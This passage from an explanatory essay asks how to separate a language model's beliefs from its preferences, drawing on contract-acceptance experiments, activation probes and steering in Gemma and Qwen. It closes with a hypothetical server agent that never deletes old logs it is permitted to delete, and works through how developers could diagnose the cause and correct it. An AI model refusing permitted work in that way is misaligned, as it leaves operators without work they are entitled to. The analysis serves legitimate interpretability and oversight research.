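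*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also predicts a model's new choices well, using weights that describe how the model responds to differences between its options. It treats these weights as belief-like priorities. But if a model choosing between apartments gives a lot of weight to rent, that could just as easily be a preference for cheap ones. Predicting choices well is not enough to tell us whether to call the weights beliefs or preferences.

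Separating belief from preference can change how we explain a decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts, one after another, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The models stated their chance of success before accepting or declining each contract. Every model was overconfident, but their decisions were close to rational given the chances they stated. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from accepting most contracts to accepting about half, although its stated confidence fell only a little.

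Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign of risk aversion. A model that accepts only when its confidence is above 0.8 will start declining if that confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.75, while one that needs only 0.5 will keep accepting. An observer who saw only the refusals might have thought the model had lost most of its confidence. This explanation relies on the model's own reports. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that these may not match whatever guides its decisions, though they found the reports predicted those decisions well.

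### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, fitted to predict something such as how strongly the model will prefer a task. The weights define a direction, and steering means shifting the activations in that direction while the model runs.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and fit a utility to each task. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. In Gemma, steering one task up and the other down along the probe's direction moved the chance of choosing the favored task from about 1% to about 99%.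 Random directions of the same strength had no effect. Steering had no similar effect in Qwen.

The probe might have been detecting the type of task rather than how much the model liked it. To check, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe had scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but now it scored the harmful ones higher. Scores from a similar probe on a separate program that only encodes the content of text did not reverse. This suggests that Gemma's probe tracks the preferences of whichever character the model is playing. However, a probe trained on Qwen's ordinary character gave almost no information about a version that other training had made sadistic.

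The same probe also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, without being trained to. The models may represent truth and goodness partly in the same way, or an assistant trained to be honest may prefer making true statements, in which case the probe is still measuring preference. One could test this by ordering the model to lie, but that order also reverses the scores of the program that only encodes text, so a reversal would be weak evidence.

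Other work that Gilg and colleagues cite is divided. Yi-Long Lu, Jiajun Song and Wei Wang found a single direction in a Qwen model that controls both its value judgments and its checks on whether statements are true. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models encode how harmful a request is separately from their tendency to refuse it. The second result gives more support to the idea that models encode belief and preference separately, since judging a request to be harmful is close to a belief and refusing it is a choice.

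Researchers fit probes to labeled examples, so it can be unclear whether the information was in the model or in the probe, as Richens and colleagues point out. The behavioral methods avoid this problem. Steering gives better evidence than probing because it shows that changing the activations changes what the model does.

### An agent that won't delete files

Yamin and colleagues mention a medical agent that doesn't ask its patients enough questions. It may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden. The developers need to know which, because the remedies differ.

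Consider a simpler case with numbers. A software agent looks after a company's server and never deletes the old log files. Deleting them would save space worth 1, but it might crash the server. Three agents could behave this way for different reasons:

- One expects a crash. It thinks the chance is 30%, and a crash would cost 10.
- One dreads a crash. It thinks the chance is only 1%, but it counts the cost as 300.
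- One dislikes deleting. It thinks the chance is 1% and the cost is 10, but it counts deleting any file as a loss of 2.9.

Each agent gives deletion a value of −2, so all three leave the files alone. The agent that expects a crash and the agent that dreads one are like the two women with umbrellas, since 0.3 × 10 and 0.01 × 300 are both 3. The table shows how each agent would respond to some changes.

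| Change | Expects a crash | Dreads a crash | Dislikes deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Tests convince it that nothing uses the files | 1 | 1 | −1.9 |
| A backup makes any crash harmless | 1 | 1 | −1.9 |
| Another program offers to delete the files, with the same risk | −2 | −2 | 0.9 |
| Its new task is to crash a spare copy of the server | Tries deleting the logs | Starts with something else | Starts with something else |

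The tests and the backup identify the agent that dislikes deleting, because it still refuses when nothing can go wrong. The offer from another program also identifies it, unless it dislikes letting others delete files too. Of these changes, only the new task distinguishes expecting a crash from dreading one. It makes a crash the goal, so an agent that gives deletion a 30% chance of causing one will think it worth trying. Developers could also ask each agent for the probability of a crash, or offer a bet on it with a fixed prize. If the agents are honest, the one that expects a crash should answer 30% and the others 1%.

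Internal evidence would be most useful if they weren't. If developers could find and suppress the activations that represent an expected crash, the agents that expect or dread a crash should start deleting the files, and the one that dislikes deleting should not. Developers would learn less from pushing along a preference direction like the one in Gemma, because that might make all three agents delete the files by raising the value of deletion, regardless of what had lowered it.

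If the agent expects a crash, the developers should find out whether it is right. They can show it the evidence if it is wrong, and should otherwise leave it alone. They should not reward it for deleting files. With a bonus of 2.1, it would delete these files while still expecting a 30% chance of a crash. The bonus would also affect its behavior elsewhere, because it would now delete files whenever it thought the risk was below 31%, rather than below 10%, including on servers where the danger is real.

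Evidence can also persuade an agent that dreads a crash, but only if it brings the agent's estimate of the risk below 1 in 300. The developers may prefer to change how bad the agent considers a crash, which would also affect every other decision it makes that risks one.

If the agent dislikes deleting files, no evidence about crashes will help, and the developers have to change the preference or work around it. They might keep some of it in case the agent is wrong about the server. If the risk of a crash is really 30%, the agent's dislike of deleting files is all that stops it from taking a risk it doesn't know about.
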